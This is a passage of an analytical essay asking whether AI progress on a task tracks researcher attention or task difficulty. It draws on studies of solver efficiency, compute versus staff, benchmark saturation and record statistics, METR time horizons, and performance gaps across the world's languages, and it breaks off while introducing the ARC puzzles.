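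The satisfiability figure is weaker still, because nobody measured the two-year doubling time directly. Johannes Fichte, Markus Hecher and Stefan Szeider compared old and new solvers and concluded that better methods mattered at least as much as better hardware. Erdil and colleagues derived the doubling time by combining this conclusion with the usual assumption that hardware doubles in efficiency every two years. The competitions that Grace examined had doubling times of 5 to 14 years. With those, the ratio would be between about 0.6 and 1.7, and satisfiability might no longer be an exception. This is a rough check, because those competitions covered only a few years.

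Thorsten Koch and colleagues ran old and new linear programming solvers on old and new machines. Erdil and Besiroglu report that, over about two decades, methods became roughly nine times faster for ordinary linear programs and 50 times faster for mixed-integer ones. Using the mixed-integer figure with the same author count would raise the ratio from 1.5 to about 2.7. The reinforcement-learning figure, from a study by Florian Dorner, measures how much practice a program needs rather than how much computation, so "efficiency" doesn't mean the same thing in all four fields.

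The counts of authors raise similar problems. For vision, Erdil and colleagues counted only people whose papers were labeled as both computer vision and deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. Few papers had both labels in 2012, so this group grew from a small base. A count of everyone in computer vision would probably show slower growth and therefore a higher ratio. The linear programming label probably covers many people who use the technique without trying to improve the solvers. Erdil and colleagues had too little data to choose between labels in a more principled way.

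The intervals in the table come from a Bayesian analysis, which starts with a range of plausible values and narrows it using the data. All four intervals include the values from 1.28 to 2.42, so the fields, including satisfiability, could all have the same r, or their values could differ several-fold. Each estimate rests on a single figure for efficiency growth, which is too little to test whether the Jones law describes the field.

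The analysis also assumes that λ is positive, so it estimates how much effort matters without testing whether it matters at all. The ratios could look just as similar if authors simply moved into fields in proportion to how fast those fields were improving. The table is therefore evidence against the idea that fast fields are merely easier and attract no more authors than other fields, but it cannot show that the authors caused the faster progress.

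### Researchers and computing power

If we measure research effort by counting people, we may credit them with progress that depended on computing power. AI researchers test ideas by training models, and the computing power available for these experiments has grown along with the number of researchers.

Many AI researchers think cheaper computing contributed more to progress than researcher effort did. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. One question asked participants to estimate how much slower AI would have progressed over the past decade if only half as much of a given input had been available. They thought progress would have slowed most if computing costs had fallen half as much, and least with half the researcher effort or half the progress in algorithms. Funding and work on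 training data ranked in between. Participants thought every input had contributed substantially.

The answers varied widely, and Grace and colleagues suspect that some participants misunderstood the question. More participants than expected answered that halving an input would have made no difference or would have prevented all progress. The inputs also overlap, since funding pays for researchers and researchers produce algorithms. Finally, the question was about progress in AI capabilities as a whole, which comes directly from larger training runs as well as from better algorithms.

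Researcher effort can matter even if halving it slows progress only modestly. With a λ of 0.4, halving the number of researchers would initially slow progress by about 24%. The slowdown would then shrink, because the smaller group would have used up fewer of the easy improvements.

The survey treated researchers and computing as separate inputs, but each may be of little use without the other. To test this, Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between the two at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. This is the percentage by which a company raises its ratio of computing power to staff when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing. If it is well above 1, one input can largely replace the other, while if it is near 0, more of one achieves little without more of the other.

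Two versions of the same model produced opposite results. The version that measured research computing by its total amount produced an elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing of 2.58, which means that each could easily replace the other. The version that measured it by the number of experiments a company could run at the size of its largest models produced an elasticity of −0.10. The theory does not allow a negative value, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more large experiments.

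The disagreement is about how the price of research changed. A unit of computation became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought far more of it per employee. But their largest models grew so quickly that the cost of an experiment at that size rose faster than wages. Which measure of price is right depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

The data are too poor to decide between them. Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, one for each company and year, and no direct record of research computing. They assumed every company always used one third as much computing for research as for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. As they point out, this amounts to assuming the number of large experiments never changed, which could badly distort the second estimate. The ratio also appears to conflict with Epoch AI's estimate that only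 about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development computing that year went into final training runs, though the two sources may define training differently.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) proposes a single measure of research effort that combines human researchers, computing for experiments, and computing for running AI systems that help with research. It weights the growth of each by its share of spending, because a company that minimises its costs will spend the most on whatever contributes the most. It estimates that r is about 1 for AI, because efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have both the staff of leading companies and the supply of chips.

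This figure is very rough. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of efficiency growth ranging from 1.5-fold a year, for training small models, to tenfold a year, for the whole process of building a model. If research input triples each year, these imply an r of about 0.4 and 2.1. They found no data on how much companies spend on running AI systems for research, and left this input out. It may no longer be small, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If total input is now growing faster than threefold a year, the same efficiency growth implies a lower r.

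One proposal is for companies to give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing, which would also address reverse causation. The relationship between labour and computing is still so uncertain that *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves shortages of experimental computing out of its model.

In comparisons between fields, uncertainty about computing matters as much as uncertainty about authors. If researchers need large experiments to make progress, a field with many people and little computing power will improve slowly, and someone who counted only the people would wrongly attribute the slow progress to task difficulty.

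### Design complexity and the ability to experiment

Another approach models the technology instead of the people working on it. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) treats a technology as a set of parts, each with its own cost. Changing one part also changes the costs of the parts that depend on it, so each change affects d parts in total. An inventor picks a part at random, draws new costs for all d parts, and keeps the change only if their total cost falls.

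Larger clusters of linked parts are much harder to improve. Suppose a random change gives each affected part a new cost between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. If a part that stands alone costs 0.1, a change will improve it one time in ten. If three linked parts each cost 0.1, a change must bring their total below 0.3, which happens only about once in 220 attempts.

After many attempts, cost falls according to

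cost ∝ t^(−1/(γd))

where t is the number of attempts and γ is the difficulty of improving a single part. If γd is 1, every doubling of attempts halves the cost. If it is 3, every doubling reduces the cost by about 20%, a typical figure for industrial products. When some parts have more connections than others, the ones that are slowest to improve set the long-run rate. The model can then produce long periods without progress followed by sudden large gains, much like the rare jumps in the histories of textbook algorithms.

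This is compatible with explanations based on attention. The design determines how quickly cost falls with the number of attempts, not with time, and somebody has to make those attempts. If we define efficiency as the inverse of cost, the equation becomes the Jones law with λ equal to 1 and β equal to γd. Design complexity is therefore an explanation of why β differs between tasks. A field with a complex design could still keep pace with a simpler one if its research effort grew fast enough.

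Unlike most accounts of difficulty, this one lets us measure difficulty without relying on past progress. Engineers already chart which parts of a product affect which others, and McNerney and colleagues proposed using these charts to predict how fast different technologies improve, but did not test the idea. They also noted that γ is hard to measure independently and that the number of attempts can only be roughly approximated, for example by cumulative production or research spending.

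In these models, inventors also search blindly, whereas real inventors use what they know. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) criticises this and similar models for leaving out the exchange between science and technology.

That exchange is central to how the economist Richard Nelson explains why some human abilities advance so much faster than others. In *On the Uneven Evolution of Human Know-How*, Nelson (2002) accepts that resources are one obvious reason. For example, drug companies have neglected certain tropical diseases because treating patients in poor countries brings little profit. But he doubts that resources explain enough. Doctors can cure Hodgkin's lymphoma and testicular cancer, while breast cancer has resisted continuing efforts to cure it.

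In Nelson's view, the main difference is how easily people can experiment. Progress is fast when they can specify exactly what they changed, see reliable results quickly, and repeat the success elsewhere. Medicine often meets these conditions because a treatment can be a well-defined substance. Sailors could use lime juice against scurvy long before anyone knew about vitamins. A teaching method is much harder to specify, may work for one teacher and fail for another, and may take years to show its lasting effects.

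If Nelson is right, extra researchers will achieve little in a field where experiments are uninformative. He calls it a poor bet to spend heavily on improving practice where understanding is weak, and recommends building up the underlying science first. He cites his earlier work with Edward Wolff, which found that industries advance faster when they draw on stronger sciences. But most of his evidence comes from contrasting cases, and he describes the essay as a preliminary exploration. He does not compare how much effort went into each cancer or each teaching method, so his examples cannot show how much of the difference in progress would remain if effort were equal.

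The strength of a science also depends partly on past attention. Nelson notes that electrical and chemical engineering developed as fields of research because the industries that used them were growing in importance, and that the transistor gave people a reason to fund materials science. Some of the difficulty of research in a neglected field may therefore result from the neglect. More funding might do little for such a field at first, and much more once researchers have found better ways to experiment.

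## What benchmark histories show

Few fields have both a count of researchers and a record of efficiency. Benchmark histories allow a much broader comparison because they cover hundreds of tasks, but they leave out most of the effort behind the results. They also track the best score rather than the resources needed to reach it, so scores can rise because of larger models as well as better methods.

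*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva et al., 2022) covers 3,765 benchmarks and 947 tasks in computer vision and language processing. Its data come from Papers With Code, a public website that linked machine-learning papers to their benchmark scores. Only 51% of the benchmarks had results from three or more dates. The rest, which include the benchmarks that researchers neglected most, have too little history to use in a comparison of progress.

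Researchers' attention was very uneven even among benchmarks of the same age. Of the language datasets with first results in 2018, the most-used 22% appeared in as many papers as all the others combined, and for vision datasets the figure was 21%. When Ott and colleagues included datasets of every age, the top 10% in language and the top 5% in vision matched all the rest.

### Why a curve goes flat

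Ott and colleagues used a clustering program to group the state-of-the-art curves by shape, including only those with at least five entries over at least a year. This left 1,079 curves from 654 benchmarks, since some benchmarks have more than one scoring rule. The program put 460 curves in a group that mostly rises steadily, 378 in one that levels off early, and 241 in one that stays almost flat and then jumps.

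A benchmark's progress curve can flatten because methods have stopped improving, researchers have lost interest, or scores have reached the benchmark's ceiling. If methods stopped improving while many people kept trying, that would be evidence that progress follows task difficulty. A loss of interest would be evidence that it follows attention. A ceiling is evidence for neither, because scores can't rise further even if methods improve.

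The scores look the same in all three cases. Telling them apart would require a record of failed attempts and a reliable estimate of the highest achievable score, and Papers With Code had neither. People who try and fail to beat a record often don't publish. The highest achievable score can be well below 100% if the answer key contains mistakes. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, OpenAI found that many of the tasks models often failed had faulty checks that rejected working solutions.

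Missing data can also flatten a curve. Ott and colleagues picked 20 datasets at random and found 7,595 papers that introduced or cited them. They read a sample of 365 citing papers, of which 14 reported a new record. This implies about 291 record-setting papers in total, but Papers With Code held only 95, about a third. Because the estimate rests on 14 papers, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth to three-fifths. Even at the top of that range, enough records are missing to make an improving task look stuck, or to make several small steps look like one sudden jump.

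To compare tasks with different scoring rules, Ott and colleagues divided each gain by the total gain on that benchmark:

r_i = (R_i − R_(i−1)) / (M − A)

R_i is the i-th record, A is the first and M is the last. These values add up to 1 on every benchmark, whether the score rose by two points or by sixty, so the maps show when each benchmark's gains came but not which benchmarks gained most.

For vision, the maps contain patterns that "elude simple narratives about benchmark intensity and progress". This is evidence against a close match in timing between activity and gains, though busier tasks may still have improved more overall. The language maps are evidence against a simple explanation based on difficulty. From 2019, new records stopped on many language benchmarks, and these were not concentrated in particular kinds of task. If some kinds were much harder than others, we might expect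 their benchmarks to stall first, although benchmarks can also stall because researchers abandon them for new ones.

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) tried to measure saturation on 60 language benchmarks. They call a benchmark stagnant if the leading models' scores are too close to separate statistically, and saturated only if those scores are also near the ceiling. But their index uses only the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, divided by the margin of error, so a benchmark on which the top five models tied at 30% could count as highly saturated.

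By this index, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated. That count depends on how heavily the index discounts large tests, since it treats a test of 10,000 questions as if it had 100. With the actual question counts, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category (out of five), though their ranking changed little.

After accounting for a benchmark's age, Akhtar and colleagues found no significant link between its saturation and its citations (p = 0.12) or its appearances in companies' technical reports (p = 0.73). This is weak evidence against the idea that progress follows attention. Most of the benchmarks entered the sample because companies or researchers used them widely, so there were few neglected ones for comparison. The saturation index also measures how closely scores bunch together, not how far they have risen.

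### Records without progress

Attention produces records even when methods don't improve. Any study that counts records therefore needs a null model, a calculation of how many would occur by chance. Suppose submissions arrive one after another and their scores are independent random draws of equal quality. The k-th submission is equally likely to hold any rank among the first k, so it sets a record with probability 1/k. The expected number of records after n submissions is

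1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n ≈ ln n + 0.58

If scores were independent draws from the same distribution, ten submissions to a benchmark would set about 2.9 records on average, counting the first submission, and 100 would set about 5.2. Progress would appear greater on the benchmark with 100 submissions, even though its later methods were no better on average than its earlier ones.

The best score on a benchmark can rise simply because more methods are tested, even if none is more accurate than the others. Suppose every method has a true accuracy of 80%, and luck moves each score up or down by about 1.3 percentage points, a typical amount for a test of 1,000 questions. The best of ten scores would average about 82%, and the best of 100 about 83%. In practice the effect would be smaller, because similar methods tend to get the same questions right.

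Chance also affects the shape of the curve. More than half of the 5.2 expected records come from the first ten submissions. If submissions arrive at a steady rate, the curve will climb quickly and then level off even without a ceiling or loss of interest, much like the curves in the early-levelling group that Ott and colleagues found. For luck alone to keep producing records at a constant rate, the number of submissions would have to grow exponentially.

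Genuine progress should produce more records than chance alone. If every method beat the one before it, 100 submissions would set 100 records. But publication habits make the comparison difficult. If 100 equally good teams tried a benchmark and only those that set records published, the public history would contain about five results, all of them records, and would look like unbroken progress. Ott and colleagues did not compare their curves with a chance baseline, which would have required data on the unpublished attempts.

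The same problem affects research on who sets records. *Research community dynamics behind popular AI benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed, Barredo and colleagues, 2021) linked about 2,000 results on 25 benchmarks to the people and institutions behind them. Communities were more likely to improve the state of the art if they persevered, included several institutions, and combined universities with companies. The European Commission's AI Watch reported in *AI research* (2021) that including a large technology company also raised a community's chance of success.

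Some of the advantage of persevering may come from making more attempts. In the random-draw model, a community that makes half the submissions will set half the records on average. Large companies can also contribute computing power, which a count of researchers doesn't include. Reverse causation is also possible, because a community that is doing well has more reason to continue. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues limit their conclusions to these popular benchmarks. Their study compares groups working on the same benchmarks, so it provides little evidence about why popular tasks might improve faster than neglected ones.

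### Attention to a dataset and attention to a task

Researchers often test methods for one task on a dataset built for another. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) used Papers With Code to study 133 broad machine-learning tasks between 2015 and 2020. Researchers used borrowed datasets at least 71.9% of the time in more than half of the vision tasks, but less than 27.4% of the time in half of the language tasks.

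Image generation is an extreme case, since only 7.49% of its papers use datasets developed for that purpose. Researchers in the field regularly use ImageNet, which was built for recognizing and locating objects. Counting every paper that uses ImageNet as effort on object recognition would therefore include a good deal of work on image generation.

Koch and colleagues also found that researchers were concentrating on fewer datasets. They measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if papers use every dataset equally and 1 if they all use the same one. By 2020 the median across tasks was 0.60. After allowing for the size and age of each task's literature, they estimated that the coefficient had risen by about 0.11 in five years. The increase was smaller in language research. Across the field, datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses.

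Some of this attention may have little to do with how easy a task is. Ott and colleagues compared 20 heavily used datasets with 20 rarely used ones. Half of the popular datasets had a first or last author from a leading company or university, compared with a fifth of the others. A third of the popular datasets came with their own leaderboard, and none of the unpopular ones did.

A famous author or a leaderboard can attract researchers to a problem without making it easier, so these features might help separate the effect of attention from that of difficulty. But leading laboratories may also choose problems that look ready to be solved, in which case their prestige would not be a valid instrument for attention.

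The data for such studies have become harder to collect. Papers With Code shut down in July 2025, although Coursera notes that its past data remain public. *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* (Niels, 2026) describes a revival of the site by a member of the open-source team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The revived site had about 3,000 results in May 2026, and its coverage started with models that work with Hugging Face's own software library.

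State-of-the-art results now appear largely in company announcements rather than research papers. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) examined 139 model releases from 11 developers in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks highlighted in the announcements, 63.2% were used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in a single release. A benchmark that appears only once has no progress curve. Companies also choose which results to highlight, so a gap in the record may mean that a model did badly, that nobody tested it, or that the company preferred a different benchmark.

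### Task length in different domains

One way around incompatible scoring rules is to express every score in human working time. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete half the time. Length here means the time a skilled person would need. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied this measure to nine benchmarks. The model's chance of success on a task of length t is

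P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β · log₂(h/t)))

where h is the time horizon and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Multiple-choice tests need an extra term for lucky guesses. Where METR had only a model's overall score, it set β to 0.6, the average on its own software tasks. A model that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks would then succeed on about 35% of two-hour tasks.

For mathematics contests, programming and science questions, time horizons were roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more and doubled every two to six months. On tests of using a computer through its screen or web pages, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate, which put them about two years behind. The time horizon of Tesla's self-driving system doubled only about every 20 months.

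Low performance on computer-use tests does not imply slow progress. METR suggests that poor tools may explain some of the performance gap. On OSWorld, one of these tests, more than 75% of a sample of failures involved inaccurate mouse clicks. Inaccurate clicking is a specific problem that targeted work might fix, and it needn't affect how fast the underlying models improve.

Self-driving is harder to explain by attention alone, because the field has received heavy investment for many years. But the evidence comes only from Tesla's system. METR took Tesla drivers' reports of how far the car travelled before they had to take over, and converted the distances into time by assuming average speeds of 30 mph in cities and 60 mph on highways. Drivers may have used the system mainly where they expected it to work. METR thinks Waymo, a rival, was probably far ahead, but Waymo did not publish the data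 needed to measure its rate of progress.

Driving also differs from the other domains in its hardware limits. A car has to make most of its decisions with its onboard computer, while a language model can run in a data centre and grow as its developer buys more chips. Time horizons reflect gains from both better methods and more computation, so their slower growth in driving could partly be due to tighter hardware limits, as well as a harder task or less productive research.

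The estimates of how long the tasks take humans were also rough. For one mathematics benchmark, a METR researcher timed himself on sample problems. For programming, he used times he remembered from practising for job interviews. On some video tests, the length of the video barely affected a model's success, so METR left them out of the main comparison. METR regards each benchmark's result as noisy and puts more weight on the overall pattern.

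METR also did not choose the domains at random. It warns that people may create benchmarks mainly where they expect progress in the following months, which would make rapid improvement look more common than it is. In January 2026, a researcher who worked on the time-horizon measure wrote for METR that most benchmark developers, including his own team, make tasks that models cannot yet do but may be able to do in one or two years.

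AI systems have since improved at software tasks beyond the range that METR can measure reliably. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In mathematics, AI systems now solve open research problems, not just contest questions. For computer use, METR's January note repeated the 2025 gap without a new measurement. The note also gave Claude 4.5 Sonnet a horizon of only about two minutes at making coffee in the real world, so some physical tasks were still far behind.

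Waymo already carries paying passengers without a human driver in several US cities. METR notes that the company has claimed thousands of miles between human interventions since 2017, but finds the claim hard to interpret. This evidence is not enough to calculate a doubling time, but it suggests that Tesla's slow improvement may not represent the whole field.

### One score for many tasks

The similar growth rates in mathematics, programming and computer use may have a common cause. Ott and colleagues suggest that techniques passing between fields help explain sudden bursts of progress. Convolutional networks spread from images to text classification, and Transformers later moved from language to vision. Now that a single language model can perform many tasks, improving it may raise scores on all of them without a separate community working on each.

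The statistical evidence for this kind of spillover comes from models that predict many benchmark scores with a single number. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combines 1,324 scores from 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks in the equation

score = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b determines how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The equation explained an average of 81% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25.

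If this equation were exactly right, attention to a particular task would have no separate effect on progress on that task. Frontier capability has risen by about 0.55 units a year, which would raise scores around the midpoint by about 14 percentage points a year on a benchmark with an α of 1, and by about 28 on one with an α of 2. Scores on different tasks would therefore rise at different times and speeds, but only because their benchmarks had different values of D and α.

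This is not independent evidence that difficulty causes those differences, because the equation infers D from the scores themselves. A benchmark that developers have neglected will receive a high difficulty rating if models do badly on it. The estimated difficulty of the newest and hardest benchmarks is also probably too high, because models have few good scores on them.

Models also rank similarly on different benchmarks. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The median was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. If progress came mainly from work on particular kinds of task, we might expect a larger difference.

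Some of the correlation between benchmark scores arises because models improve over time. As Epoch AI points out, models released years apart differ on almost any task, so benchmarks that cover a long period will show higher correlations. Scores on two tasks could rise for unrelated reasons and still be correlated, because newer models do better on both. Developers may also work on many popular benchmarks at once, which would raise the scores together and look like spillover even if each gain required separate work.

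Results that differ from the single score's predictions suggest that targeted effort still matters. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports that Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on software repairs and worse on GeoBench, which requires understanding images. Google's Gemini models did the reverse. This is weak evidence that the two companies concentrated on different abilities. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a smaller second factor that favoured autonomous agent work over vision and mathematics, but its statistical significance was borderline.

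Epoch AI now updates the single score as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which still combines results from many benchmarks. The index mostly compares general-purpose models on digital tasks, especially mathematics and reasoning, so it cannot show how much self-driving or robotics gains from the same advances. Even among digital tasks, the best test of spillover would be whether scores also rise on benchmarks that no developer is targeting, but those benchmarks have the fewest scores.

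## Similar tasks under different amounts of attention

Chess and translation differ in difficulty as well as in the attention they receive, so comparing them leaves both explanations open. Better comparisons keep the task roughly the same while attention changes. Languages offer many of these, since people everywhere want to translate text and get questions answered, but researchers concentrate on a few languages. Prizes and public evaluation programmes offer others, because they draw attention to a task at a known date. A single AI model can also be a test case if its developer defends it better against some kinds of misuse than others. In all these comparisons, other things change along with attention.

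### Languages and the people who study them

*The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) sorts nearly 2,500 languages into six classes by how many labelled datasets and Wikipedia pages each one has. The seven languages in the top class, which include English, Spanish and Japanese, have 2.5 billion speakers in total. The 2,191 languages in the bottom class have about a billion speakers and almost no data of either kind.

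The number of speakers does not explain the gap between languages in data, research and translation quality. Joshi and colleagues compare two national languages with 29 million and 18 million native speakers. The larger has 2 million Wikipedia articles and 69 labelled datasets, while the smaller has 5,500 articles and two datasets. Papers on the larger language have increased steadily, but researchers mostly ignored the smaller one until recently. The larger also has some of the best online translation, while the little available for the smaller is much worse.

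Related languages can differ just as much. When a multilingual program matched English sentences with their translations, its error rate was 7.8% for Arabic and 60.7% for Amharic, another Semitic language. But Amharic has nine grammatical features that take forms absent from all the better-resourced languages, and Arabic has none. Joshi and colleagues see Amharic's higher error rate as a result of neglecting such languages, though the unusual features might also make Amharic harder.

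Money seems to influence which languages researchers study. Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, searched more than 60,000 papers for mentions of each language. The approximate GDP of a language's speakers predicted the number of papers much better than the number of speakers did, although GDP and speaker numbers are strongly correlated. Papers that covered more languages did not receive more citations, so academic incentives did little to correct this.

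Speakers' wealth is a poor instrument for attention, even though it doesn't make a grammar any easier. Wealthier speakers probably also put more text online, and that text improves language models whether or not anyone studies the language, so wealth can't isolate the effect of research.

Measured performance is also uneven across languages. Blasi and colleagues found published speech-synthesis results for more than 630 languages, but quality for most of them was about half that of the best English system. The established question-answering benchmarks covered only 17 languages, so nobody could say how well the methods worked for thousands of others.

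### Whether grammar makes a language hard

Neglected languages might lag because they are harder for machines to learn. Many build long words out of many parts, so each word has many rare forms. Linguists can describe this property without knowing how well computers handle the language, so it offers an independent measure of difficulty.

*Are All Languages Equally Hard to Language-Model?* (2018) found that models did worse on languages with more complex word forms. Some of the same researchers re-tested this finding on a larger sample in *What Kind of Language Is Hard to Language-Model?* (Mielke, Cotterell and colleagues, 2019). They trained a separate model for each language on translations of the same texts. The texts were European Parliament debates in 21 languages and 106 Bibles in 62 languages.

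They measured how many bits of information a model needed to predict each sentence. A model that finds a sentence unlikely needs more bits. They then fitted the equation

y_ij = n_i · exp(d_j) · exp(ε_ij)

where y_ij is the number of bits for sentence i in language j, n_i is the amount of information in the sentence, d_j is the difficulty of the language, and ε_ij is random variation. Because n_i is the same in every language, d_j should show how hard a language is regardless of what its speakers talk about.

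With equal data, the differences between languages were fairly small. Across the Bibles, d_j had a standard deviation of 0.076 for models that read pieces of words, so a language one standard deviation harder than average would need about 8% more bits for the same content. Part of this variation came from the translators, since d_j differed by about 0.05 among eleven German Bibles. Bits and translation errors aren't directly comparable, but these differences are far smaller than the nearly eightfold difference in error rates between Amharic and Arabic.

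Mielke and colleagues also found no significant link between difficulty and the complexity of word forms. German and Hungarian were the hardest languages to model, and English and Lithuanian were the easiest, even though Lithuanian has elaborate word endings. Finnish, which had looked hard in 2018, became much easier, presumably because the newer models were better tuned. Some of a language's apparent difficulty may therefore come from flaws in the methods.

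The best predictor of difficulty in the Bibles was the number of different words in the text. Mielke and colleagues suggest that a Bible may be too short to teach a model a large vocabulary, in which case the problem is a shortage of data. But languages with complex word forms also tend to have large vocabularies (the correlation was 0.69 in the parliamentary debates), so the 2018 finding may still be right.

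In *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?*, Arnett and Bergen (2024) tried to separate the effect of grammar from the effect of training data. They compared agglutinative languages such as Turkish, which use a separate word part for each grammatical meaning, with fusional languages such as English, which often pack several meanings into one part. Across 1,989 small models covering 252 languages, performance was worse on the agglutinative languages even when the models were trained on the same number of tokens.

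The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into pieces for the model, seems to explain little of the gap between agglutinative and fusional languages. Cutting words in the wrong places may make their parts harder for the model to learn. But the cuts matched the boundary between a word's stem and its ending more often in agglutinative languages (66%), where the model did worse, than in fusional ones (53%). How evenly the tokenizer used its vocabulary explained only a small part of the gap.

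The better explanation was that the same content takes more bytes to store in some languages than in others. A Latin letter takes one byte, while a character in the Khmer script takes three. Arnett and Bergen call the resulting ratio the byte premium. If a language has a premium of 3 relative to English, 30 megabytes of training text in that language contain only as much content as 10 megabytes in English.

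Arnett and Bergen examined models whose training data had been scaled up to allow for this, and the gap was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.077). They concluded that models do worse on some languages because of differences in data, not grammar.

*Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology* (Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux, 2025) argues that this conclusion is too strong. The models with scaled data also had different tokenizers, larger vocabularies and a different set of languages, and any of these could have narrowed the gap. Prediction error was also still about 8% higher for agglutinative languages. If there were no true difference, a gap this large would turn up in about one of every 13 repetitions (p = 0.077).

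Poelman and colleagues also doubt that anyone can compare prediction error across languages. Equally good English translations of a Spanish sentence may be easier or harder to predict than the Spanish, depending on their wording. They propose training pairs of models on the same language that differ only in whether their training data are adjusted for the byte premium. They suggest another measure of difficulty, the number of different word pieces that can follow a given piece. It averages about 2 in English and 7 in Finnish, but they have not yet tested whether it predicts how well models perform.

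The wider literature tends to support Arnett and Bergen's view. *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* (Shani, Reif and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research and finds that gaps between languages often shrink when researchers equalise how they split and encode text and how much of it they train models on. A shared tokenizer, for example, tends to split text in well-resourced, Latin-script languages into longer, more informative pieces. Developers could change this, so attention can remove this difficulty.

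Similarity between languages may matter too. *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) reports that, among eight European languages, translation was easier between those with similar ancestry and grammar. If this holds more widely, research on English will help with Dutch more than with Amharic, and Amharic will need more research of its own to reach the same level.

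### Neglected languages since 2024

Recent models still do worse in languages with less data. In *Left Behind* (Beibitkhan, 2026), eight models scored 13.8 to 16.7 percentage points lower in Kazakh and Mongolian than in English on 50 handwritten questions. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026) tested three models on the grammar of different languages, and all three were more accurate on languages that Joshi's classification ranks as better resourced. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) gave five models the same evidence in English and 16 other languages, and the gap with English broadly widened as resources fell. These results confirm the gap but don't identify its cause, because poorly resourced languages also tend to have different scripts, less efficient tokenization and fewer benchmarks.

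Changes over time are more informative. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tested 53 models released between May 2024 and June 2026. Each model translated English sentences into another language and back, and three AI judges rated how much of the meaning survived. Over this period, the average score rose from 0.82 to 0.85 for the ten best-resourced languages and from 0.33 to 0.51 for the ten worst-resourced.

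The well-resourced languages had little room to improve. They closed 17% of the distance to a perfect score, while the neglected languages closed 27%. The neglected languages still improved faster, but by a much smaller margin than the raw scores suggest.

Burkert and colleagues put a language in the top group partly because every major AI developer trained and tested models on it, so the languages that gained most had received the least dedicated work. This counts against the idea that a language improves only when people work on it specifically. The gains more likely spilled over from better general models, although developers may also have collected more text in those languages without saying so.

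The main confounder is the volume of text. Translation quality correlated at 0.86 with the logarithm of a language's share of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages. That would account for about three-quarters of the variation between languages. English makes up 41% of the collection, while Fijian and Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan, each make up about 0.0001%. Text volume only partly reflects researcher attention, because most of this text comes from people who were not trying to help AI research.

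Some languages have received more investment than their share of web text would suggest. Korean and Arabic make up less of Common Crawl than Czech and Indonesian do, but only Korean and Arabic get dedicated work from all the major developers. Comparing progress in these four languages would help separate the effect of investment from that of text volume, though Korean and Arabic also differ more from English than Czech does. Burkert and colleagues acknowledge that their scores cannot separate a model's weakness in a language from the difficulty of translating between that language and English.

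There is some direct evidence that organised effort can help neglected languages. Blasi and colleagues credit the UniMorph project with much better coverage of inflection, the task of producing forms such as "runs" from "run". The project brought together experts on many languages at relatively low cost. This worked because inflection needs only small, carefully prepared datasets. Translation needs far more text and computing power, and its coverage continued to follow population and wealth. A similar effort would probably have achieved less for translation, so attention and difficulty both mattered.

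### The ARC puzzles before and after a prize

The ARC puzzles are one of the clearest examples of a task being used deliberately to attract researchers. The AI researcher François Chollet published them in 2019 to test how well programs handle unfamiliar problems. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People find the puzzles easy, and two testers scored 97% and 98% on the hidden set of puzzles.

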